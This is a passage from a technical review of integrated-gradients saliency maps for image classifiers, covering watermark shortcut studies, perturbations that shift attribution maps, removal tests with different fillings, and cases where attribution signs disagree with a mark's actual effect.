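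Clark and colleagues go further and describe attributions as largely independent of the model. Their own figures make that hard to accept in full.

Under the usual code, pixel brightness alone would give the marked area a relative importance of about 1.4. Dividing the IG values by 1.4 leaves about 1.2 for balanced networks, 1.3 for confounded ones and 1.7 for those trained without the watermark. The division is rough because it uses averages over many pictures, but it suggests that gradients were larger on the watermark than elsewhere and that training affected the size of the difference.

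The 2 percent figure also understates the effect of training, because the calculation pools marked and unmarked pictures, and the big gap between them dominates the total variance. In the comparison of confounded with balanced networks, the presence of the mark explained 70 percent of the variance. Training explained 2 of the remaining 30 points, or about 7 percent. Across all three kinds of network, training explained 11 of the remaining 36 points, or nearly a third. A fainter watermark would probably have narrowed the gap between marked and unmarked pictures and made training look even more important.

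The watermark affected the output of networks that never saw it in training, so their bright maps were not false alarms. Their AUROC was 0.898 on clean pictures, 0.871 on balanced ones and 0.847 on confounded ones. The balanced and confounded test sets both have the watermark on half their pictures and differ only in which animals have it. Since performance was worse when most of the marks were on dogs, the watermark must on average have pushed these networks towards "cat". The three AUROCs were in the same order with random positions and with the reversed colour code.

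So these networks had not learned to connect the watermark with either class, but it still affected their output. An attribution to the watermark could accurately reflect that effect without indicating a learned shortcut. Clark and colleagues ask whether attribution identifies features that are informative about the class, and their results show that IG does this poorly. They had the marked and unmarked copies needed to measure how the watermark changed each picture's score, but they report accuracy for whole test sets instead, so their results don't show whether the maps matched those changes.

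Taking absolute values probably also hid some of the difference between confounded and balanced networks. A confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", so the watermark's attributions would tend to have a positive total in a map of the dog score. In a balanced network, the watermark's positive and negative attributions might largely cancel. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance regardless of class. This suits a study of ordinary heat maps, but it leaves open whether signed IG maps would have separated the networks better.

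Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, give some evidence that keeping the signs of attributions helps. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and varied the proportion of zebra training pictures with a watermark. They then averaged the signed attributions over named regions, such as the eyes, the mane and the watermark, and took the absolute value only at the end. The watermark ranked clearly among the most influential regions once about 15 percent of the zebra pictures had it, well before accuracy differed greatly between pictures with and without it.

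These maps came from LRP, so the result may not hold for integrated gradients. The watermark was also a stronger clue than in the cat and dog study, because no horse picture had one in training. Either of these differences, or the averaging, could explain the clearer signal.

### Other tests of the same question

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues or an independent replication by early December 2026. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied a similar question, with IG among the methods they tested, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, and trained some networks to rely on the tag. To confirm this reliance, they added the tag to pictures from other classes, which switched the answer to the tag's class more than 85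 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent in their normal networks.

They then compared each IG map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

| Pictures | Networks that relied on the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
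| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dog photographs, the maps were almost equally close to the ideal whether or not the network relied on the tag, which agrees with the watermark study. For hands, the gap between the two kinds of network was considerable. How well IG separates them evidently depends on the pictures and the task, so the 2 percent figure, which comes from one small architecture and one watermark, may not hold in other settings. The normal networks here may also have responded to the tag, because the check counted only changed labels and would have missed smaller changes in the score.

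The confounded cat and dog networks used both the animal and the watermark, in unknown proportions, so both studies leave it unclear how much attribution the watermark should have received. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) removed this ambiguity by assigning labels to bird photographs at random and then altering the pictures in one class, for example with a watermark or a blur. Only the alteration could then predict the label, so any network with high accuracy had to use it.

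In networks with over 95 percent accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have been in the altered area. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. When the altered area covered 40 percent of the picture, the best method put 69 percent of its attribution there on average. IG was not among the five, and nobody seems to have combined this design with IG and the three training sets of the watermark study.

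People who read the maps don't necessarily correct for these weaknesses. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Adebayo and colleagues told some of their 200 participants which spurious signals to look for, but even these people did not reliably reject the faulty networks when they had only saliency maps.

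Researchers still use attribution to look for watermark shortcuts, among them Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, who co-wrote the horse study. Their later paper with Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), breaks a picture into a sum of predefined patterns and assigns attributions to the patterns instead of to pixels. When the attributions reveal a suspicious pattern, the researchers remove it from the input, which blocks the shortcut if the network was using one.

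## Injections that leave a pretrained network's answer unchanged

Most people who make an IG map use a network that someone else trained, often on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Clark and colleagues deliberately taught their network to link a watermark with a class, but nobody planted such a link in these pretrained networks. If added pixels change a pretrained network's map, a planted shortcut can't be the reason, although the network may have learned unknown associations from its training photographs.

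Much of the research on pretrained networks uses attacks, which search for the change to an image that most alters the saliency map while leaving the predicted label the same. This is a harsher test than putting a sticker in the corner of the image, because the attack chooses pixels for their effect on the map.

### History: attacks on saliency maps, 2017 to 2019

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked three attribution methods, including IG. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network, classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The predicted label stayed the same for every image, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

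A control experiment changed every pixel value by the same amount, up or down at random. Even then, the maps before and after shared on average less than 30 percent of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, for IG as well as the other methods. Two unrelated maps would share only about 2 percent, because 1,000 pixels are about 2 percent of a 224 by 224 image. The maps kept their overall shape under the random changes, but the optimised changes shifted the centre of the attribution much further. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

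Ghorbani and colleagues also tried to move attribution to a chosen place. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they shifted the focus of the IG map from the truck to a cloud above it. They give examples of this attack but no averages, because each picture needs its own target region. The cloud was in the original photograph, and they also changed pixels outside it. The example therefore shows that attribution can move to an irrelevant region, but not that it moves to something added to the picture.

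Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tested targeted changes more systematically. They attacked six methods, including IG, on the pretrained network VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. They altered each image so that its map would match that of a different photograph. A picture of a dog, for example, might end up with the map of a cat. The altered maps closely resembled their targets on all three similarity measures. No label changed, and the median distance between the network's outputs before and after was around 0.001. They attribute the maps' vulnerability to the curvature of the network's output, which is discussed in "Finding out why the attribution moved".

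These results don't establish that the altered maps were wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues say that a saliency map can correctly describe the network's behavior on both pictures, and they attribute the difference to the network's gradients, which change sharply between the two. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) suggests that the altered picture may instead contain stronger evidence for the same label in a new place, in which case the map should move there.

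Subramanya and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using patches that change the label. Since they altered only the pixels inside the patch, they knew the patch had caused the new answer. They mainly tested Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network, and did not test IG. They checked some results with occlusion, which slides a small black box over the picture and records how far the score falls.

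The patch covered 8 percent of the picture, in a corner away from the main object. On a VGG-19 network, an ordinary patch, optimised only to change the label, received 76 percent of the Grad-CAM heat. A patch also optimised to receive little heat got 6.8 percent, slightly less than its share of the area. It still produced the intended wrong label in 78 percent of the pictures, compared with nearly 100 percent for the ordinary patch.

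This attack moved heat away from a chosen place. In a further experiment, Subramanya and colleagues tried to move heat towards the opposite top corner. The corner's share of the heat rose from 1.7 to 7.6 percent, which made the map more uniform but did not make the corner stand out.

### Faint pixels from another photograph

The earlier attacks on IG required access to the network's internal workings. In *EXIAA* (November 2025), Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo described one that requires only predictions and maps. They blended faint pixels from a second photograph into the original. The second photograph came from the class the network ranked second, so a dog picture might receive pixels from a cat picture. They tested IG and two other methods on a pretrained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches and relates them to one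 another.

The change in a map is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new attributions, divided by the total absolute attribution in the old map. The control was Gaussian noise, which is random changes drawn from a bell curve. The table shows some of the results for IG on ResNet-18. The blend weight is the strength of the added pixels, and the next column gives the share of the second photograph's positively attributed values that went into the blend.

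| What they added | Blend weight | Share of values used | Change in IG map | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels from another photograph | 0.09 | 20% | 84.5% | 5.08 points |
| Gaussian noise | 0.09 | 20% | 74.8% | 2.05 points |
| Pixels from another photograph | 0.09 | 1% | 28.1% | 1.22 points |
| Gaussian noise | 0.09 | 1% | 31.1% | 0.50 points |
| Pixels from another photograph | 0.03 | 50% | 66.3% | 2.12 points |

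Pesce and colleagues compared their method with noise at equal settings and concluded that their method changes maps significantly more. For IG on ResNet-18, this was true when they added many pixels, but noise changed the map slightly more when they added the fewest.

Comparing noise and blended pixels at equal settings also favours the blended pixels, because they changed the network's confidence more than twice as much. The second and last rows give a fairer comparison of how far a map can move while the output stays nearly the same, because confidence changed by about 2 points in both. In those rows, noise changed the map by 75 percent and the blended pixels changed it by 66 percent. Noise also changed the IG map more on the vision transformer, by 46 percent compared with 38, when confidence changed by about 1.1 points. The noise in these comparisons had a higher blend weight, so it may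 have been easier to see.

Pesce and colleagues checked whether people would notice the changes using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Their graphs show high similarity, though somewhat lower than for noise at the same settings. They don't report how many pictures kept their label. Most probably did, because the average change in confidence was small, but any photographs that were close to a tie between two classes may have switched.

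The results don't show where the attribution went. The added pixels were scattered over the picture, and the measure doesn't account for distance. If the attributions in a row of four pixels go from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 0, the change is 100 percent. It is also 100 percent if they go to 0, 1, 0, 1, where the new attribution is at the far end of the row.

Pesce and colleagues selected the added pixels because they were evidence for the runner-up class, and adding them changed the network's confidence. Some of the change in the maps may therefore accurately reflect the network's response to those pixels.

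### Noise, rotation and compression

In April 2026, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, which tests saliency maps under changes that images undergo in ordinary use. It rotates each image by 15 degrees, shifts it sideways by 20 pixels, brightens it by half, adds Gaussian noise, or compresses it heavily as a JPEG.

The suite keeps only pairs with the same predicted class, so it does not count a changed answer as an unstable explanation. In some conditions, the two predictions differed in up to 99 percent of pairs.

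The benchmark covers four attribution methods. Besides IG and Grad-CAM, these are GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over randomly sampled points between baseline and input, and LIME, which hides parts of the picture and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ran them on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The pictures came from ImageNet, from MS-COCO, which has everyday scenes with several objects, and from CIFAR-10, which has very small images that they enlarged. The scores for ImageNet, averaged over the networks and the five changes, were:

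| Method | Structural similarity | Rank agreement | Overlap of top 100 | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| IG | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

IG came second on all three datasets, far behind Grad-CAM. The suite rescales the correlation between the two rankings so that 0.5 means no relation, and IG's rank agreement of 0.603 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. An overlap of 0.06 means that the two lists of 100 top attributions typically had about 11 entries in common.

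Grad-CAM's lead doesn't mean it more accurately shows what the network used. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out that a perfectly stable method can still highlight irrelevant features. They also suggest that Grad-CAM's maps, which have only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, smooth over local changes. Rotating or shifting the image further disadvantages fine maps because the suite compares maps position by position without first aligning them, so an IG map that followed a dog exactly as the picture turned would still lose points.

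The figures for how many pairs passed the filter are inconsistent. The highest pass rates in any condition were 88.1 percent for rotation, 0.6 percent for shifting, 9.0 percent for brightening, 94.4 percent for noise and 11.7 percent for JPEG compression. These maximums average 41 percent, yet the reported average for ImageNet is 63 percent, so it is unclear how many pairs each score represents. The COCO results need particular caution because the networks had a new output layer for that dataset but no fine-tuning, so their predicted classes were probably arbitrary.

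IG maps remain unstable on more recent networks. In November 2026, Myana and colleagues tested six pretrained networks, three convolutional and three transformer. They gave each photograph 50 random perturbations and recorded the largest change in its IG map, then searched for perturbations that would change the map more while keeping the predicted class. The optimised perturbations changed the IG maps between 1.8 and 3.7 times as much as the random ones, depending on the network. These perturbations were spread over the whole picture, and the measures compare entire maps, so these results also don't show where the attribution went.

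### Patches that change the label

When a small patch changes the label, the network's answer depends on the patch, so a saliency map that moves to the patch is correct. Raj, Jha and Jha (2019), in *Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested IG on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches that made the pretrained network Inception v3 output "banana", "toaster" or "baseball". Most of the pixels with the highest attributions were in the patch.

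They then masked the 0.4 percent of pixels with the highest attributions, about 360 in an image of Inception v3's usual size. This changed the label in these proportions of the pictures:

| Picture | Label changed after masking |
|---|---|
| With banana patch | 99.7% |
| With toaster patch | 98.1% |
| With baseball patch | 99.2% |
| Without a patch | 33% |

The baseball patch had 2,500 pixels, so Raj and colleagues masked at most about a seventh of it. The masking result is good evidence that IG had found pixels the answer depended on, because masking tests the network as well as the map. But the paper doesn't report the share of attribution inside the patches or how often the original label returned.

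Other attribution methods can miss a patch of this kind. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) introduced the technique that Raj and colleagues used for the baseball patch. In the plain gradient maps examined in *LaVAN*, the most active patch-sized block very rarely overlapped the patch. Saturation may explain the difference from the IG result, since it can leave small gradients on a patch that decides the label.

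Plain gradients did somewhat better in a different test. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer made 608 pictures, each by altering a single region of a photograph until Inception v3 labelled it "wolf spider". Gradient maps, guided backpropagation (a variant of gradient maps) and LIME all located the altered region better than random guessing, and LIME was the most accurate. The comparison did not include IG.

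All three methods also highlighted pixels elsewhere. Göpfert and colleagues expected this, because the network uses the whole picture, so the unaltered parts can contribute to the new label. Heat outside a label-changing patch is therefore not necessarily an error. It is much harder to defend a map that gives the patch almost no heat, like the Grad-CAM maps that Subramanya and colleagues produced.

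### Which results apply to small distractors

Ordinary marks that nobody optimised, such as watermarks and tags, give the most direct support for the claim that a small irrelevant mark draws IG attribution while the answer stays the same. The main evidence is still the watermark study, which used small networks trained for the study. None of the experiments on pretrained networks described here added a mark of that kind. "Checking whether the network used the distractor" covers a pretrained ResNet-50 and distractors that were already in the photographs.

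Ghorbani and colleagues used optimised changes to move IG attribution onto a cloud without changing the label, and Dombrowski and colleagues used them to make IG maps match chosen targets while keeping the output almost constant. Both groups altered pixels throughout the image and chose the changes for their effect on the map, so we can't use their results to predict what a sticker in one corner will do. The blended pixels in *EXIAA* have the same limitation. The label-changing patches were confined to one place, but the network's answer didn't stay the same.

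Noise and other general corruptions add no mark to the image, so they can't show that attribution moves towards one. But faint noise alone can replace most of the highest-scoring pixels in a pretrained network's integrated-gradients map, so a low overlap between the maps before and after adding a sticker doesn't show that attribution moved to the sticker. A useful control is to add noise that changes the class score by about as much as the sticker did, and measure how much attribution the sticker's region gains in each case.

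## Checking whether the network used the distractor

To test whether a network used a distractor, an experimenter has to run the network with and without the distractor and compare the class scores. Integrated-gradients maps are a separate measurement that may or may not agree with the scores.

| | The mark's region gains attribution | The mark's region gains almost none |
|---|---|---|
| **The class score changes when the mark is added** | The network used the mark in this picture. The map is right about that, but the sign and size of the attribution may still be wrong. | The network used the mark, and the map doesn't show it. |
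| **The class score hardly changes** | The mark makes no net difference in this picture. Its attribution comes from opposing effects inside the mark or from dimmer images on the path. | There is no sign that the network used the mark in this picture. |

The rows depend on the class score rather than the label, because whether the label changes depends on how close the competing classes' scores were as well as on the mark. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) likewise measure a visual cue's effect as the drop in the predicted class's logit when the cue is removed, whether or not the label changes.

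Networks differ in the scale of their scores, so no fixed number of logits counts as a change. One way to judge a shift in the score is to compare it with the shift caused by putting an equally large patch of ordinary background in the same place.

The result in the top right cell can easily occur by accident. If a black sticker lowers the dog logit from 8 to 7 and the baseline is black, the sticker's attribution is zero. Completeness still requires the total attribution to fall by 1, so the whole loss appears on other pixels. Someone looking at the map would see the dog or the background fade, with no attribution on the sticker to show that it was the cause.

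The bottom row applies only to the picture tested. With the score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ from the first section, removing the mark has no effect, but the network would still output "dog" for the mark alone. It is worth testing for this by pasting the mark onto a plain background or a picture from another class and running the network on the result, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they added the copyright tag to a picture of a sports car.

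### Removing a region and filling the hole

For a mark that the experimenter inserted, the best comparison is the clean original, which needs no filling.

Datasets assembled from parts offer the same advantage. Wang and Lu use Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars, where the scene and a second object can both serve as shortcuts. They rebuild each picture with the same foreground but a different background or second object. They also discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious signs of editing.

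Their results are a reason to edit the picture itself rather than the network's internal values. They replaced the values at the cue's location with values from the cue-free picture, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect on the score in early layers, but much less in later layers, where the effect had already spread to other locations.

When a distractor such as a flag or a fence post was in the original photograph, there is no copy without it, so removing it means filling the region with something else. The usual fills are flat grey and flat black, and both can disturb a convolutional network. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi measured a ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed increasing numbers of 16 by 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs. They compared the flat fills with their own method, layer masking,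 which hides the region at every layer and pads its edges with neighbouring values. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which averages accuracy over all amounts of masking.

| Filling | Patches removed in random order | Most important patches removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Grey | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Layer masking | 0.58 | 0.48 |

When the removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing the most important patches first reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, the opposite of what should happen. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered dark squares look like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes, while the important patches tend to lie together, so removing them leaves one hole. Much of the accuracy lost in the random condition was therefore caused by the filling.

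The fill colour can also favour a particular wrong answer. With the bird blacked out, the network often classified pictures of prairie grouse as "black grouse". The outline of the hole can also suggest the missing object, for example when the hole has the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses. A rectangular hole avoids that, but it may cover things the experimenter wanted to keep, and it may itself look like a box or crate.

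Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they process a picture as separate patches and can leave some out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples where transformers still classified the picture correctly with patches left out, while a ResNet-50 misclassified the masked pictures as plausible alternatives.

Blurring the distractor leaves no hard-edged hole, but it removes less of the distractor. *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes that even a strong blur usually leaves a region's average colour largely intact, and that colour from just outside the region can leak in. A red marker, for example, becomes a reddish smudge. If the network relies on redness, the score may hardly change, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the marker didn't matter.

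The choice between grey and blur can change the result greatly. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept the pixels that best preserved a vision transformer's output and replaced the rest with grey or blur. For a picture of a spaniel, the class probability was 0.34 with grey and 0.93 with blur. For a coucal (a bird), it was 0.26 with grey and 1.00 with blur. The comparison favours blur, because the method used blur when choosing which pixels to keep. But the same pixels were visible in both conditions, so the difference came from the filling alone.

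Inpainting uses a second model to fill the masked region with plausible content. The result looks natural, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that the model may restore the removed content. For example, if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is a snout. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adds that such fillings are complex and can introduce their own artefacts. Retraining the network on masked images accustoms it to masking, but the experimenter is then testing a different network from the original.

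None of these fillings is neutral, so a removal test on a natural region needs a control. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a dog logit of 8.0. Greying out a lamp post behind the dog lowers it to 6.8, and greying out an equally large patch of bare wall lowers it to 7.0. Most of the 1.2 drop then probably comes from the grey filling, and the post may account for only about 0.2. Repeating the test with a second filling takes little extra computation. If one filling raises the logit and the other lowers it, the region's effect remains unclear.

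### When attribution and removal have opposite signs

Even with a perfect removal test, the IG attribution of a mark can have the wrong sign. Let $a$ stand for the object and $d$ for the mark, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the score be

$$f(a, d) = a + d - 1.5\,ad$$

The object and the mark each score 1 alone. Together they score 0.5, so adding the mark to the complete object lowers the score by 0.5.

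With a baseline of 0, the path to $a = d = 1$ has $a = d = \alpha$ throughout. The gradient with respect to $d$ is $1 - 1.5a$, which on the path is $1 - 1.5\alpha$. It is positive until $\alpha$ reaches two thirds and negative after that. Its average is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - 1.5\,\alpha)\, d\alpha = 1 - 0.75 = 0.25$$

IG therefore gives the mark and the object +0.25 each, which add up to the score of 0.5, as completeness requires. The arithmetic is right, but the mark lowered the score in this picture, so a reader would be wrong to take its positive value to mean that it helped.

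If the coefficient is $c$ instead of 1.5, the mark's attribution is $1 - c/2$ and its effect on the complete object is $1 - c$. These have opposite signs when $c$ is between 1 and 2. At $c = 2$ the attribution is zero, although the mark lowers the score from 1 to 0. This case also belongs in the top right cell of the table, but it doesn't involve a black sticker.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study every method that satisfies completeness and treats inputs separately when the model does, which includes IG. They prove that for such methods, a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the input would increase the score, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the score is insensitive to the input. If the set of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no way of inferring such behaviour from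 the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The main theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that IG maps of trained networks are no better than random guessing. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. Their theorems also concern changes to one input near its current value, whereas removing a sticker changes many pixels by a lot. Their practical advice still suits a distractor test well. They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then running it repeatedly to find out.

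### Marks that help in partial pictures and hurt in complete ones

The formula above was chosen to make the signs disagree. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image classifiers, in work published in October 2026. They divide a picture into square patches and write $v(S)$ for the target class's logit when only the patches in $S$ are visible and a fixed filling covers the rest. Let $N$ be all the patches, $D$ the region in question and $C$ everything except $D$. The region is a contextual distractor of strength $\gamma$, a positive number, if

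$$v(N) - v(C) \le -\gamma$$

This definition adds a minimum drop in the logit, $\gamma$, to the one from the first section. It is a removal test with a threshold and uses no attribution method. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) uses a looser version, in which the region only has to be harmful in some partial picture.

In the red-marker experiment from the first section, Nagarajan and colleagues divided each cat picture into 64 patches. They showed the network 2,000 random selections of the patches outside the marker, with each patch equally likely to be shown or hidden. For each selection, they measured how much adding the marker changed the cat logit. They then ranked the selections by the cat logit without the marker.

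| Network | Marker's effect in the weakest 20% of contexts | Marker's effect in the strongest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.351 | −0.373 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.917 | −1.331 |

This makes sense if the network treats the conspicuous red marker as evidence of "some marked animal" when little else is visible, and of "dog" when the choice is between a dog and an obvious cat. This explanation is a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

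The averages come from 100 pictures per network that Nagarajan and colleagues chose because the sign reversed in them. They show that the reversal happens, but not how often, and the paper doesn't report how many pictures failed the selection. Nearly all the "strong" contexts were random selections with about half the patches hidden, so −0.373 is an average over partial pictures. The definition requires the effect in the complete picture, which could be larger or smaller.

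The test on pictures without added marks used a pretrained ResNet-50 and regions that people had judged not to be part of the main object. In one strong but incomplete context from a picture of a stove, adding the fire lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire's Shapley value was +3.60. For a flagpole, adding the American flag lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05, and the flag's Shapley value was +3.76. The network classified both complete pictures correctly, so the predicted labels did not reveal either effect.

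The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players, which here are image patches. The method starts from a fully covered picture, uncovers the patches in random order, records how much the logit changes as each one appears, and averages each patch's changes over many orders. A patch can have a positive average even if it lowers the logit when uncovered late, because it raises the logit when uncovered early.

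Kera and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors contribute 5 each. The group earns a bonus of 60 if all the useful players are present and neither distractor is. The useful players alone are therefore worth 100. Adding both distractors lowers the total to 50, yet each distractor's Shapley value is +3. A distractor removes the bonus only if it arrives fifth, after all four useful players, which happens in one order out of 30. Its average loss is therefore 60/30, or 2, and subtracting this from its regular contribution of 5 leaves 3.

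The marker results fit this explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as a single player and varied the chance that each of the other patches was visible. On ResNet-50, the marker's average credit was about 0.6 logits higher at a 20 percent chance than at 80 percent. They propose dividing credit with the least core instead (see "Other remedies, and testing whether a remedy works").

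### What these results imply for IG

Nagarajan and colleagues measured Shapley values rather than running IG, but their results are relevant to IG because the two methods are closely related. Sarpong and Commey point out that the IG formula is identical to the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value from players that are either present or absent to quantities that can increase gradually. Both methods divide the difference between the baseline's score and the full image's score among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over intermediate images. Either method can therefore credit an input for raising the score in intermediate images even if it lowers the score in the full image.

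*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) shows that IG and Shapley values agree when the score is a sum of separate functions of each input. They also agree for $a + d - 1.5ad$. The mark, $d$, raises the score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25, which is also its IG attribution. This follows from a theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. He extended a game to players who take part with some probability, and proved that integrating the gradient of the extended game as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this theorem to compute Shapley values.

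A real network isn't a function of that kind. The Shapley value's in-between images have some patches at full strength and the others covered, while those for IG with a black baseline are dimmed copies of the whole picture, in which the stove and the fire are both faintly visible. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) shows how much the two methods' results can differ. IG gives 1 and 0, as in the first section, but the Shapley values are ½ and ½, because whichever input is added second raises the score from 0 to 1.

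IG could plausibly assign positive attribution to the fire or the red marker, but the published figures don't establish this. The missing experiment is to sum the signed IG values over the marker in each cat picture and compare that sum with the change in the cat logit when the marker is removed from the complete picture.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

Some researchers avoid removal tests by building a network in which part of the image cannot affect the output. Any attribution to that part is then an error, and the test doesn't require filling in removed pixels.

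In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a square. They used VGG11 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, to process each photograph separately, with its own output. The score for the top left photograph therefore could not depend on the other three, including the one in the opposite corner, which showed the same class.

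IG gave the disconnected photographs no attribution when applied at the input, because the gradient with respect to those pixels is zero everywhere on the path. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the target class, although only one could affect the score. RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records the resulting scores, gave noisy maps for about half the pictures.

They also ran the networks in the ordinary way, over the whole square at once. IG's positive attributions at the input were then almost as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. This doesn't show that IG failed, because the network could now use all four photographs. Two dogs of different breeds share many features, so a photograph of one can raise the score for the other's breed.

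Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, trained a network similar to VGG16 that could not use the bottom 24 percent of the picture. It still classified reasonably well, with the correct class among its top five answers 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for a version that could use the whole picture. They tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods on pictures with one object in the part the network could use and another in the bottom strip.

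Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the size of the map in the strip by its size in the whole picture, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. Grad-CAM scored about 22 percent. Unlike the distractor share, this score isn't a share of the heat, and a uniform map would score about 49 percent. Grad-CAM's heat was weaker in the strip than elsewhere, but it should have been zero there because the network did not use the strip. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each location separately, scored zero. Grad-CAM applies one weight to an entire layer of feature responses, so responses in the strip get the same weight as responses that the network uses. The study did not test IG, which would give the strip zero for the same reason as in the experiment by Rao and colleagues.

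So Grad-CAM can highlight pixels that the network had no way of using, whereas an exactly computed IG map cannot.

That holds only for the score that IG explains, which may differ from the prediction people care about. Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, built networks that predict a direction. One half of each picture determined which way the output arrow pointed, and the other half determined only its length, which the final step discards. In the worst case, Grad-CAM computed on the raw outputs put 72 percent of its attribution on the half that could not change the predicted direction.

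The 72 percent figure is for Grad-CAM on 30 artificial test pictures, in a network that processed the two halves separately and was not doing classification. It is therefore weak evidence of how much attribution a sticker would get in an IG map. When a single network processed both halves, the Grad-CAM maps for the raw outputs and for the direction were nearly the same, but the second half was then no longer guaranteed to be irrelevant.

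Zaqy and Bent also show by calculation that IG can make this mistake. In their example, input $a$ sets the arrow's angle and input $b$ changes only its length. Computing IG on the raw outputs and converting to a direction at the end gives $b$ an attribution of about −2.56, whereas computing IG on the angle itself gives $b$ zero.

In an ordinary classifier, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a mark raises every logit by 1, the total attribution in an IG map of the dog logit rises by 1, and removing the mark lowers that logit by 1. The two measurements agree, but the probability of "dog" is the same with or without the mark. It therefore helps to record all the logits in a removal test and check whether the gap between "dog" and its closest rivals changes.

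## Finding out why the attribution moved

If a mark gains attribution while the class score stays the same, the cause may be the mark's colour or the way integrated gradients divides credit between the mark and the object. The cause may also be in the network, which may have steep gradients on dimmed images, have learned to use the mark to cancel noise, or have a score surface that bends sharply. Several of these causes can act in one picture, and they need different responses. For example, changing the baseline deals with a colour effect but not with a network that uses the mark as further evidence of a dog. Each small formula below isolates one cause and comes with a check that works on real photographs.

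### Distance from the baseline

IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a mark can gain attribution just by being bright. Suppose a linear network gives one pixel a weight of 0.3. The pixel's attribution depends on its own colour and on the baseline's:

| Pixel | Black baseline | Mid-grey baseline | White baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
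| Mid-grey | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Black | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 |

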